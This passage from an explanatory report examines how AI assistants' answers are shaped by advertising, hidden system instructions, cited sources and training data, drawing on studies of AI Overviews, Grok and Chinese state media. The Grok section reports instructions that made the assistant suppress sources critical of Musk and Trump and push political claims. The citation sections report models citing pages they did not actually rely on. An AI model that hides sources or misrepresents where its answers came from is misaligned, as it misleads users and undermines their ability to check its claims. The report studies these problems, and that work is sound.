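A company can also pay the assistant's owner directly. When OpenAI announced plans for advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that they would appear below the answer, labelled and visibly separated from it. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see users' conversations, and that it would not place advertisements near topics such as health and politics. It began testing them in the United States in February, on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. Google, which already sold advertisements in AI Overviews, marks them "Sponsored". Anthropic said in February that its assistant, Claude, would remain free of advertising.

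Users can see from a label of this kind which box someone paid for, but not whether the answer above it is independent, and nobody outside the company can easily check. If the company earns money whenever users click on an advertisement for the memory supplement, an answer that leaves them mildly interested will earn more than one that puts them off. As with feeds, keeping whichever version earns the most could be enough to produce favourable answers, even if nobody orders them. This possibility is a reason to check, but it isn't evidence that any company has done it.

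The paid box is visibly labeled, but AI answers don't label pages that were written to be picked up by them, although these pages may influence the answers more directly than the box does.

### Grok's hidden instructions

An assistant's owner can steer it by writing the instructions that the model receives before every question, without having to fill the web with pages or buy space. In 2025, three incidents involving Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, showed how a small change to those instructions can affect an assistant's answers.

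In February, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X posts, even ones about baseball. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person, but it began publishing Grok's instructions.

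The worst incident came in July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had added instructions for Grok, including not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault.

The incidents differ in what they show about intent. Someone plainly meant to protect Musk and Trump in February and to push a political message in May, though xAI's statements are the public's only evidence that these people acted without permission. In July, the company wanted a blunter assistant and apparently did not foresee the result. The effect on users is the same whatever the intent. An instruction of this kind applies to every conversation the software handles, so a few sentences can change answers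 for everyone within hours. A government that plants articles has less direct control, because an assistant may not find them.

People noticed the May and July changes because the replies were bizarre or offensive and appeared publicly on X. The February instruction is more worrying because it removed certain sources without leaving a trace in the answer. A user who received a polite, well-sourced answer without them would have had no reason to complain. People discovered the instruction only because Grok disclosed its instructions when asked.

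Nobody measured whether these changes altered what people believed. The crude ones may have persuaded few people and damaged Grok's reputation. The Yale experiment on historical summaries gives a better idea of what a subtle change might do. In that experiment, hidden political instructions shifted readers' views slightly without making the text inaccurate.

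## Why citations do not settle where an AI answer came from

AI assistants often attach links to their answers. With patience, a reader who suspects steering can check whether a cited page exists and whether it supports the claim. Finding out whether the model relied on that page, and why it cited that page instead of another, usually takes an experiment.

### An answer with a good link

Suppose someone asks an assistant about the memory supplement. It answers, "The supplement modestly improves recall in people over 60", and links to a health website where the same statement appears. But the model had learned the claim in training, from a manufacturer's press release that hundreds of websites copied. It would have given this answer without the health website, and its search only found a page that matched.

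| Question | How to check | Result for the invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the page exist? | Open the link | Yes |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the page | Yes |
| Did the model rely on it? | Change or remove the page and run the model again | No |
| Why this page? | Swap it with another page that supports the claim and run the model again | Unknown |

The citation is accurate, but it leaves out the press release. If the health website corrected its page, the assistant could still repeat the claim and cite a different page. A reader who had checked the link would be more confident in the answer but still wouldn't know where it came from.

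### Does the page exist?

Language models sometimes produce web addresses that have never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents, all from 2025 or earlier. They counted a link as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this test, 3% to 13% of each system's links were invented, with the highest rate coming from a Gemini agent that wrote long reports with more than 100 links each. Some of these pages may have existed but never been archived.

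Invented links seem to be rarer in recent everyday use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that only 1% to 2% of cited links were invented. Invented links are also the easiest fault to fix, because software can test every link before the user sees it. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-testing tool, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%.

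### Does the page support the claim?

Xu and colleagues studied Google's AI Overviews by running 55,393 trending queries from a server in Virginia between March 13 and April 21, 2026. They used a fresh browser for each query so that earlier searches could not affect the results. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those that began with a question word.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 claims, each containing roughly one fact and understandable on its own. It then compared each claim with the text of every page cited in the overview it came from.

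| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The end time of the 2026 Oscars |
| Cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% | The release year of the film *Good Grief* |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the source describes a loop around it) |
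| Not found in the retrieved text | 7.0% | The website AXS sells Coachella tickets |

Of the claims, 11.0% were unsupported. About 4.1% conflicted with a cited page or relied on pages that disagreed with each other, and 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. Claims missing from that text may still be true. Contradictions are more worrying, because the overview doesn't show them and, as the browser-extension trial found, overviews make people click less.

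Two people examined 100 of the checking software's verdicts and disagreed with two, both of which were too favorable to the overview. The software was less reliable at splitting the text into claims. In a sample of 100 overviews, it missed 273 facts, about one in six, and those facts went unchecked.

The 11.0% could be too high because the researchers did not collect pages from social platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, which supplied 14% of the links. If those pages supported every contradicted or missing claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, since a supporting video would not remove a contradiction on another cited page. Also, just over half of the claims in the climate category failed, largely because weather forecasts had changed by the time the researchers downloaded the pages.

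But the test was also lenient in that a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. The sample was unusual too, since about half the queries concerned sport.

### Harder questions and human judges

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found far worse results for health questions. In September 2026, they asked Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors wrote a marking scheme for each question. Google produced overviews for 96.4% of the questions.

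The researchers' software could check 12,175 statements against their citations, and it found support for only 47.1%. Because the software was stricter than human checkers, the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated that 56.7% were supported, with a plausible range of 45.3% to 68.6%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared in none of the cited pages. The researchers also found that 20.8% of statements were factual claims with no linked source.

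Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims. Different questions probably explain some of this gap. HealthBench questions are long descriptions of personal problems, with a median of 31 words, and few trending searches look like that. The standards also differed. Agnoli and colleagues seem to have required support from the pages attached to each statement, and they judged longer statements, which can fail because of a single unsupported detail. Neither percentage measures how often AI Overviews are wrong in general.

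The European Broadcasting Union's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) describes a project by this association of public broadcasters and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in mid-2025. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers, meaning that attributions were missing, misleading or wrong, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue.

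The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part. This helps keep the comparison between assistants fair, though broadcasters may still judge all of them harshly when their own reporting is at stake. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with under 25% for each of the others. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, Gemini produced more than half of the answers with such problems.

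These results are now old. On questions about BBC content, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in this one. The EBU hoped to repeat the project regularly, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026.

### Did the model rely on the page?

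*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the page supports the claim. It is faithful if, in addition, the model retrieved the page and the page helped cause it to make the claim. A model that has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from training and then cite a page that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The result looks exactly like an answer taken from the page.

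In one experiment, researchers had Command R+, a model made for answering questions from documents, write answers with citations. They then copied a few words from an answer into a passage the model had retrieved but not cited, and ran the model again. When the new answer repeated those words, the model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases. The figure was 12% when the researchers planted the words in a random passage.

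*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from this answer to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

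Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims in three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% in a set with other web text. Unlike the earlier study, Khan and Bhuyan also checked what happened without the planted words. In this check, the rate is zero by design for passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, so the planted words caused the change in those cases. For passages that the model had already cited for a different claim, the raw rate can be high even if the planted words had no effect, because the model would often have cited those passages anyway.

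Some of these cases may have a more innocent explanation. The researchers had told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the cartoon summary did contain some of the answer's words. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that answered from training and then chose the best matching page would keep citing that page, as in the supplement example.

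Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on web text. The test would probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points. But the agents had to use passages that Khan and Bhuyan supplied, and they might behave differently when they run their own searches.

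The medical study offers indirect evidence about a commercial system. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the doctors' points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. How well the cited pages supported an overview was unrelated to its score (correlation 0.01). This would make sense if Google's model mostly answered from training and found pages afterwards. Agnoli and colleagues also consider that the pages may be incomplete or out of date. The scores are a weak test, because overviews lost most of their accuracy points for omissions, which can't be detected by checking the statements that remain.

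In donated conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Amani and colleagues found that 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited. Finding a claim in an uncited page doesn't prove that the model took it from there, for the same reason that a matching citation doesn't. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any retrieved page, so the models may have produced them from training. These claims also scored lower for factual accuracy.

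### Why this page and not another?

An assistant can cite only what its search returns, and search results differ between assistants. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were the most common sources in the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but Claude's results contained neither. The assistants also cited different shares of their results, from 1.8% for Grok to 34.1% for DeepSeek.

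Nearly 30% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were not on Google's first page, but they were not necessarily worse sources. Xu and colleagues used a credibility scale for news domains that runs from 0 to 1, and cited domains averaged 0.73 while first-page domains averaged 0.61. Some of the difference is due to social platforms, which made up half of the first-page links but only 14% of the citations. The scale left out many domains, and another rating method, based on links between news sites, showed no clear difference.

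The comparison changes when it includes only the results people are most likely to read. The top result alone was more credible than the overview's sources (0.78 against 0.74), and the top five were about equal to them. This helps explain why the medical study seems to disagree. Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with only the top five results and found the overviews' sources slightly worse on four of six quality measures. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those top results, and they used commercial health publishers more often and academic and government sources less often.

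None of these comparisons isolates why an AI assistant chooses a particular page. To test that, researchers need pages that could serve equally well. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded a GPT-5.4 agent's searches on everyday questions and found 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They then changed the order or presentation of the pages, kept everything else the same, and had the model rewrite the final answer.

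Top search results probably owe most of their advantage in citations to their content rather than their position. The agent had cited 85.1% of pages that came first in a search and 42.8% of those that came fifth. But moving a page above its rival raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and a further test on other pages found no effect. Many of these swaps, however, would have moved a page by fewer than the four places between first and fifth.

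Presentation had a clearer effect. When the researchers rewrote a page with headings and lists instead of continuous prose, it received 0.5 more citations per answer on average, but the total number of citations did not rise. The rewriting also changed some wording, so layout may not be the only cause. It is also unclear whether the change helped pages that would otherwise get no citation. Still, the result suggests that publishers can get more visible credit without offering better evidence, much as Smirnov's rewritten search extracts did.

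Chance also affects which pages an AI assistant cites. When Selvam and Ghosh ran identical inputs twice, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. For some citations, there may be no explanation beyond random variation between runs.

### Signed files and AI labels

Some publishers and camera makers attach a signed record to a file when they create it, to help people check where it came from. These records are called content credentials, and the main technical standard for them is C2PA. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It combines the hash with information about who or what made the file and how it was edited, then signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid credential shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its content is true.

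A digital signature on a file doesn't cover an assistant's paraphrase of it. Suppose a hospital signs a report stating that a memory supplement improved recall in a trial of 40 people, but that the effect disappeared within a month. An assistant reads the report and writes, "A hospital trial found that the supplement improves recall." This sentence is new text, so it doesn't match the hospital's hash, and the signature can't be used to verify it. The signature on the report stays valid however badly the assistant summarises it.

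A watermark is embedded in the content rather than attached to it. In AI-written text, it can be a statistical pattern in word choice that special software can detect. Copying preserves the pattern, but rewriting the text can replace enough of the words to make the watermark undetectable.

AI labels have the simpler purpose of telling people that a machine produced something. In Simon's nine-country summary, an average of 24% of respondents had seen such a label in the previous week. Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains an EU disclosure rule that took effect on August 2, 2026. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires publishers to disclose that AI generated a text that informs the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

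A label of this kind describes how a text was made, but not where its claims came from. It can also disappear, as a signature can. If an assistant summarises a labelled article, the label stays on the publisher's page, like the notice at the foot of the Hanover Institute's articles.

Assistants could check the credentials of the pages they retrieve and show the result beside each link. Readers would then know that the hospital's report was genuine, but the model might still have learned the claim in its answer from the manufacturer's press release.

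## Why an AI answer is hard to trace to its training data

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, rather than separate records of the documents it learned from. During training, the model predicts each next word of a passage, and software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real next word more likely. The manufacturer's press release about the memory supplement would change a vast number of parameters by tiny amounts. The next document would change many of the same ones again, and the finished model contains no record of which text caused which change.

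After a model has learned from web text, its developer usually trains it further on example answers and human ratings, which can strengthen, soften or hide what it learned earlier. Most developers also don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't check whether it included a particular press release. They rely on indirect evidence, such as phrases that a model can reproduce or public collections of web text that resemble what companies use.

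### Following Chinese state media into the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most thorough attempt to follow text from its source to a chatbot's answer. It consists of six studies, five of them about China. The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They call both kinds "state-coordinated".

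The first study searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in the dataset. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions (3% to 24%, depending on the keyword), but not among those about football or the weather.

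Waight and colleagues describe the 1.64% share of state-coordinated documents as about 41 times the share from Chinese-language Wikipedia. But they counted state-coordinated documents by matching text and Wikipedia documents by web address, which leaves out Wikipedia text that other sites have copied. When they matched both by text, state-coordinated documents were 12 times as common as Wikipedia text, which is probably the fairer figure.

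Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. On other sites, the matching text was often one passage on a page with other content. Much of this text had therefore lost its link to the state before any model was trained on it, and a developer who blocked official sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

Counting by web address gives different results. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched another open collection for pages on state media's own sites. These made up 0.2% of pages in Chinese and 1.0% in Russian, but 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. In a language with few web pages, a handful of outlets can supply a large part of what a model learns.

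Li and colleagues also found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Independent public broadcasters and similar outlets supplied the rest. The latest jump came mostly from independent outlets blocking crawlers, not from controlled ones publishing more. When the researchers classified outlets by their 2022 labels instead of their 2025 ones, the share rose from 33% to 82%. State media of all kinds made up only about 0.2% of English pages in 2025.

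### What commercial models can recite

CulturaX is open, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles the training data of ChatGPT or Claude. The second study therefore tested whether commercial models had memorised state-coordinated text. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such text, gave the models the first ten words of each, and checked whether they produced a near copy of the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

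A model is unlikely to guess ten words in a row, so if it reproduces phrases that long, that is good evidence that they were in its training data. It doesn't show where the developer got them, since the same wording may have appeared on hundreds of sites. It also doesn't show that the phrases affected the model's answers to other questions.

The researchers have since repeated the test on models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on their companion website, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test, because the researchers explicitly told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer replies.

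### Does the text change the answers?

The third study is the only one in which the researchers changed what a model learned. They took copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text, and trained each one further on one of three sets of documents. The first set was news scripted by the government. The second was state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, on similar topics and from the same years. The third was a sample of other Chinese web pages.

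After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. This figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were, but some of the changes were large. For example, the original model answered that China was autocratic, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was democratic.

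Because the copies differed only in their extra training, the experiment shows that such text can cause more favourable answers. All three sets had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. The design also strengthened the scripted text's effect, since the last text a model is trained on tends to influence it most. In commercial training, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other words, and more training would follow. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

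The extra training had its strongest effect on answers in Chinese, which suggested a way to test models whose training data is secret. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that was more favourable to China, without knowing which language the question had been asked in. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

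The fifth study used questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. This time a language model judged the answers, and the same pattern appeared in GPT and Claude models. Because the researchers varied only the language of the questions, both studies show that language affects the answer, but they don't show why. Ordinary Chinese writing may also be more favorable to China than English writing is, and in the Llama experiment ordinary Chinese web pages had some effect too.

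The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable to its government the answers in its own language tended to be, compared with answers in English. This is a correlation, and the countries differ in many other ways. But the researchers didn't find the same pattern when they asked about the United States or China in those languages, so the languages don't just produce more favourable answers about every government.

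The researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports that the pattern across countries also holds for GPT-5.5. The new analysis left out questions that a model refused to answer. According to *Cross-National Audit*, GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, which makes its result harder to interpret.

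### The missing experiment

To prove that state media changed a particular commercial model's answers, someone would have to retrain the model without the state-coordinated text and compare the two versions. Only the company could do this, and it would be extremely expensive. Waight and colleagues instead argue that state control of the media is the explanation that best fits all six studies together. It seems reasonable to conclude that such text has some influence, but the studies are much weaker evidence of how much, because other causes could produce part of the difference between languages.

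A company's own rules also affect its AI's answers. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's home region affects its training data, the languages its model supports and its moderation policies, and that outsiders have difficulty separating these factors. Live search can affect answers too. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the gap to the sources and systems that chatbots rely on in each language.

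A developer could also remove the differences between a model's answers in different languages, for example by translating every question into English before the model answers or by training the model to give matching answers. The comparison that Waight and colleagues used would then show no difference, even if state media had influenced the model just as much.

In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says the results are not evidence that AI companies wanted to please these governments, or that the governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind.

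### Propaganda in a public web archive

The operators of the Pravda network may well have meant to influence chatbots. Most audits of the network have tested whether its articles reach chatbots' answers through live search. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, instead looked for the articles in the web archive Common Crawl. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

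The evidence is too weak to support DFRLab's conclusion that these pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion items, and developers filter the archive before they train on it. DFRLab also couldn't test whether a model had memorised Pravda articles, because its test model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later.

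The researchers could test older propaganda. When they typed in the opening of a January 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Perhaps Meta had filtered them out, or each page appeared too few times for the model to memorise it.

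Technical accidents can also keep a large propaganda operation's articles out of a model's training data. Many sites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their articles with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive saved their pages without the article text.

### Matching an answer to the training text

When a developer publishes all its training data, anyone can search it for the words of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The tool finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps the most unusual ones, since a phrase such as "in the middle of the" could have come from many documents. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance.

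The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The tool can search all of it in about 4.5 seconds because the researchers sorted the text alphabetically in advance, much as an index lets a reader find a name without reading the whole book. A company could build the same tool for its closed model, but outsiders can't because they don't have the training data.

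As with citations, a match doesn't prove that the model relied on the document. If an OLMo model repeated the claim about the memory supplement, the tool might list the press release, a blog that copied it and a hospital page that quoted it to dispute it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or evidence for it.

The tool can also miss the true source if the model has changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on very short pieces, but on longer ones it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name broke up the matching text. Chatbots routinely reword what they have learned, so ordinary answers probably cause the same problem.

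### Leaving a document out

Another approach is to ask how the answer would change if the model had never seen a certain document. In words, the formula is

influence of a document = how unlikely the answer is after training without it − how unlikely the answer is after training with it

A document has a positive influence on an answer if it made that answer more likely. To calculate this influence exactly, researchers have to retrain the model for every document they test, and repeat the training many times because chance makes two runs differ even on the same text. For *LoRIF* (2026), researchers trained a small model, GPT2-small, 2,550 times to measure the influence of 50 examples.

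For this reason, most researchers estimate influence without retraining. They calculate how the document would push each parameter and how the answer depends on each parameter, and then combine the two:

estimated influence = how far the document's push makes the answer more likely, adjusted for how firmly the other training text holds each parameter in place

The adjustment is the hard part because a large model has billions of parameters that affect one another, so researchers have to simplify it. The method also assumes that training continued until no small change could improve the model, but developers usually stop earlier.

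Even a perfect calculation of each document's influence can mislead when many documents make the same claim. Suppose that 300 websites copied the press release, and that the model repeats its claim 80% of the time. Without one of the copies, the model might repeat it 79.9% of the time, and without any of them, 5%. Each copy would then have an influence of 0.1 percentage points. The 300 scores would add up to 30 points, although removing all the copies would lower the rate by 75. This may well happen with Chinese state-coordinated text, which ordinary sites copy widely.

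Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether methods for estimating which training documents influenced an answer identify the right ones. They trained small models on text with certain material removed, such as every sentence linking Paris with France. By comparing these with models trained on the full text, they found facts that a model knew only if it had seen the removed sentences. They then checked whether three estimation methods ranked those sentences among the ten most influential.

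The methods often succeeded with grammar. Up to 86% of the top ten results were sentences of the right kind for one construction, but only 30% for another. The methods did worse with facts. At most 35% of the top ten results contained both halves of the fact, and at most 26% did when the models had learned from Wikipedia. With the most consistent method overall, two thirds of the top results in the Wikipedia test mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France.

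These models were tiny by current standards, and the estimates might work better on larger ones. But Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier test on much larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 results in only 30% to 55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites recent findings that the estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove documents or give them more weight.

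Some of the apparent errors may be correct. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts that its text supported. After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact and retrained the model, it got 261 of these wrong but still got the other 400 or so right. The filter may have missed some sentences, or the model may have worked out the answers from related facts and general patterns. In the second case, the answer has no source document, so a tool that names one is bound to be wrong.

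Researchers can avoid the problem of copies by removing a whole group of documents and retraining a smaller model, but they have to know which group to suspect. Waight and colleagues chose Chinese state media because they already had a large collection of it and good reason to expect an effect. Someone who gets an odd answer about a food supplement has no similar reason to suspect a particular group of documents.

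## What users know about selection, and why they are told so little

People who don't know that software ranks their feed have no reason to ask why a post came first. For *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, between April and November 2013, according to Social Science Space. They asked each person to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public story, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left anything out. When they missed a story, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

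The researchers then showed participants all of their friends' posts alongside the ones the feed had displayed. People who hadn't known about the ranking were surprised and angry, and were most upset that posts from close friends and family were missing. Participants had often assumed that friends whose posts they never saw had chosen to exclude them. Because they didn't know about the ranking, they had formed false beliefs about their friends, even though nobody had posted anything untrue.

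Twelve of the 15 people who did know had worked it out by noticing that they saw far more from some friends than from others. The sample was small, and 21 of the 40 participants worked or studied at the University of Illinois, so the 62.5% should not be read as an estimate for all Facebook users at the time.

### Knowing that a ranking exists

In 2024, 85% of internet users said they were aware of algorithms tailoring what they see, up from 81% a year earlier, according to the *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The 85% should not be read as a rise from the 37.5% in Illinois, because Eslami and colleagues asked a question that people could answer correctly only if they knew about the ranking, while Ofcom's respondents only had to say they were aware.

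Ofcom also showed people a Google search for walking boots, with the top four results marked "sponsored", and asked why those four came first. Only 51% of search engine users said the sole reason was that the sellers had paid. About a quarter said these were the most popular results, and about a quarter said they were the most relevant. Around four in ten were confident that they could recognise advertising but got the question wrong.

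Awareness of algorithms was a poor guide to whether people understood search results. Only 78% of people over 65 had heard of algorithms, but 59% of them explained sponsored results correctly, compared with 37% of those aged 16 to 24. Among search engine users, 27% believed that a website must be accurate and unbiased if it appears in the results, up from 20% in 2018. These users are presumably the easiest to mislead with a biased ranking.

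In a newer survey of 7,533 UK adults, run from September to November 2025, 81% felt confident about recognising advertising and 72% about judging whether information was accurate (Ofcom, *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles*, 2026). Ofcom had changed its methods, so small differences from 2024 mean little. The walking-boots test also suggests that people can feel confident without being skilled.

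### Knowing that a machine wrote the answer

AI answers in search are harder to ask about because people may not recognise them. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* surveyed 12,217 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US in June and July 2025. It asked whether they had seen any AI-generated answers to their search queries in the last week. Overall, 54% said yes, 27% said no and 19% said they didn't know.

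The French results suggest that some of the people who answered yes were mistaken. Google had 89% of the French search market and, as far as the Reuters Institute knew, had not yet launched AI Overviews there, but 29% of French respondents reported seeing AI answers. Some may have used Bing or counted ChatGPT as a search engine. Others may have mistaken one of Google's older answer boxes for AI.

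*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Sixty per cent said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they didn't, and 10% were unsure. According to the chart in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, the question was whether people "ever" read them, so the 60% includes people who have read one or two. Asked what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten respondents named chatbots and only 3% to 4% named search engines.

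Figures on trust depend heavily on whom researchers count. In the six-country survey, 50% of people who had seen AI answers in search trusted them and 20% distrusted them. Trust was much lower for news in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the report found that 20% of respondents trusted news in AI answers, compared with 22% for social media, 32% for search engines and 37% for news overall. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites 44% from the same report, a figure that covers only people who use chatbots for news. People who distrust chatbots are less likely to use them, so the 44% doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it.

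### What people say they click and what they click

Among people who had seen AI answers, a third told the Reuters Institute that they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Of those who trusted the answers, 46% clicked always or often, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people mainly used the links to check doubtful answers, those who distrusted the answers would probably click more. The Reuters Institute suggests that people click to learn more, or that clicking builds trust because the page matches the answer.

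Browsing records give a very different picture. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses 68,879 Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025 while an app recorded the pages they visited. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

| What the user did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
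| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The Reuters Institute's survey is hard to reconcile with web-tracking data, although the Institute describes the two as broadly in line. If a third of people clicked a source at least half the time, and everyone saw about the same number of summaries, at least 16% of summaries would get a click. Pew recorded source clicks for 1% of summaries, or 9% if clicks on ordinary results are included. The survey is probably the weaker evidence because it relies on memory, and people remember checking a source better than not checking one.

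But Pew's figures are probably too low. The researchers didn't have the pages that users had seen, so they repeated the searches in April and checked whether the page each user visited next was among the links. If a link had disappeared by then, they would have counted a click on it as leaving Google for another site. They also collected at most three source links from each summary. Agarwal and Sen's trial recorded searches live, and 28% of those with an AI Overview led to a click on an outside website.

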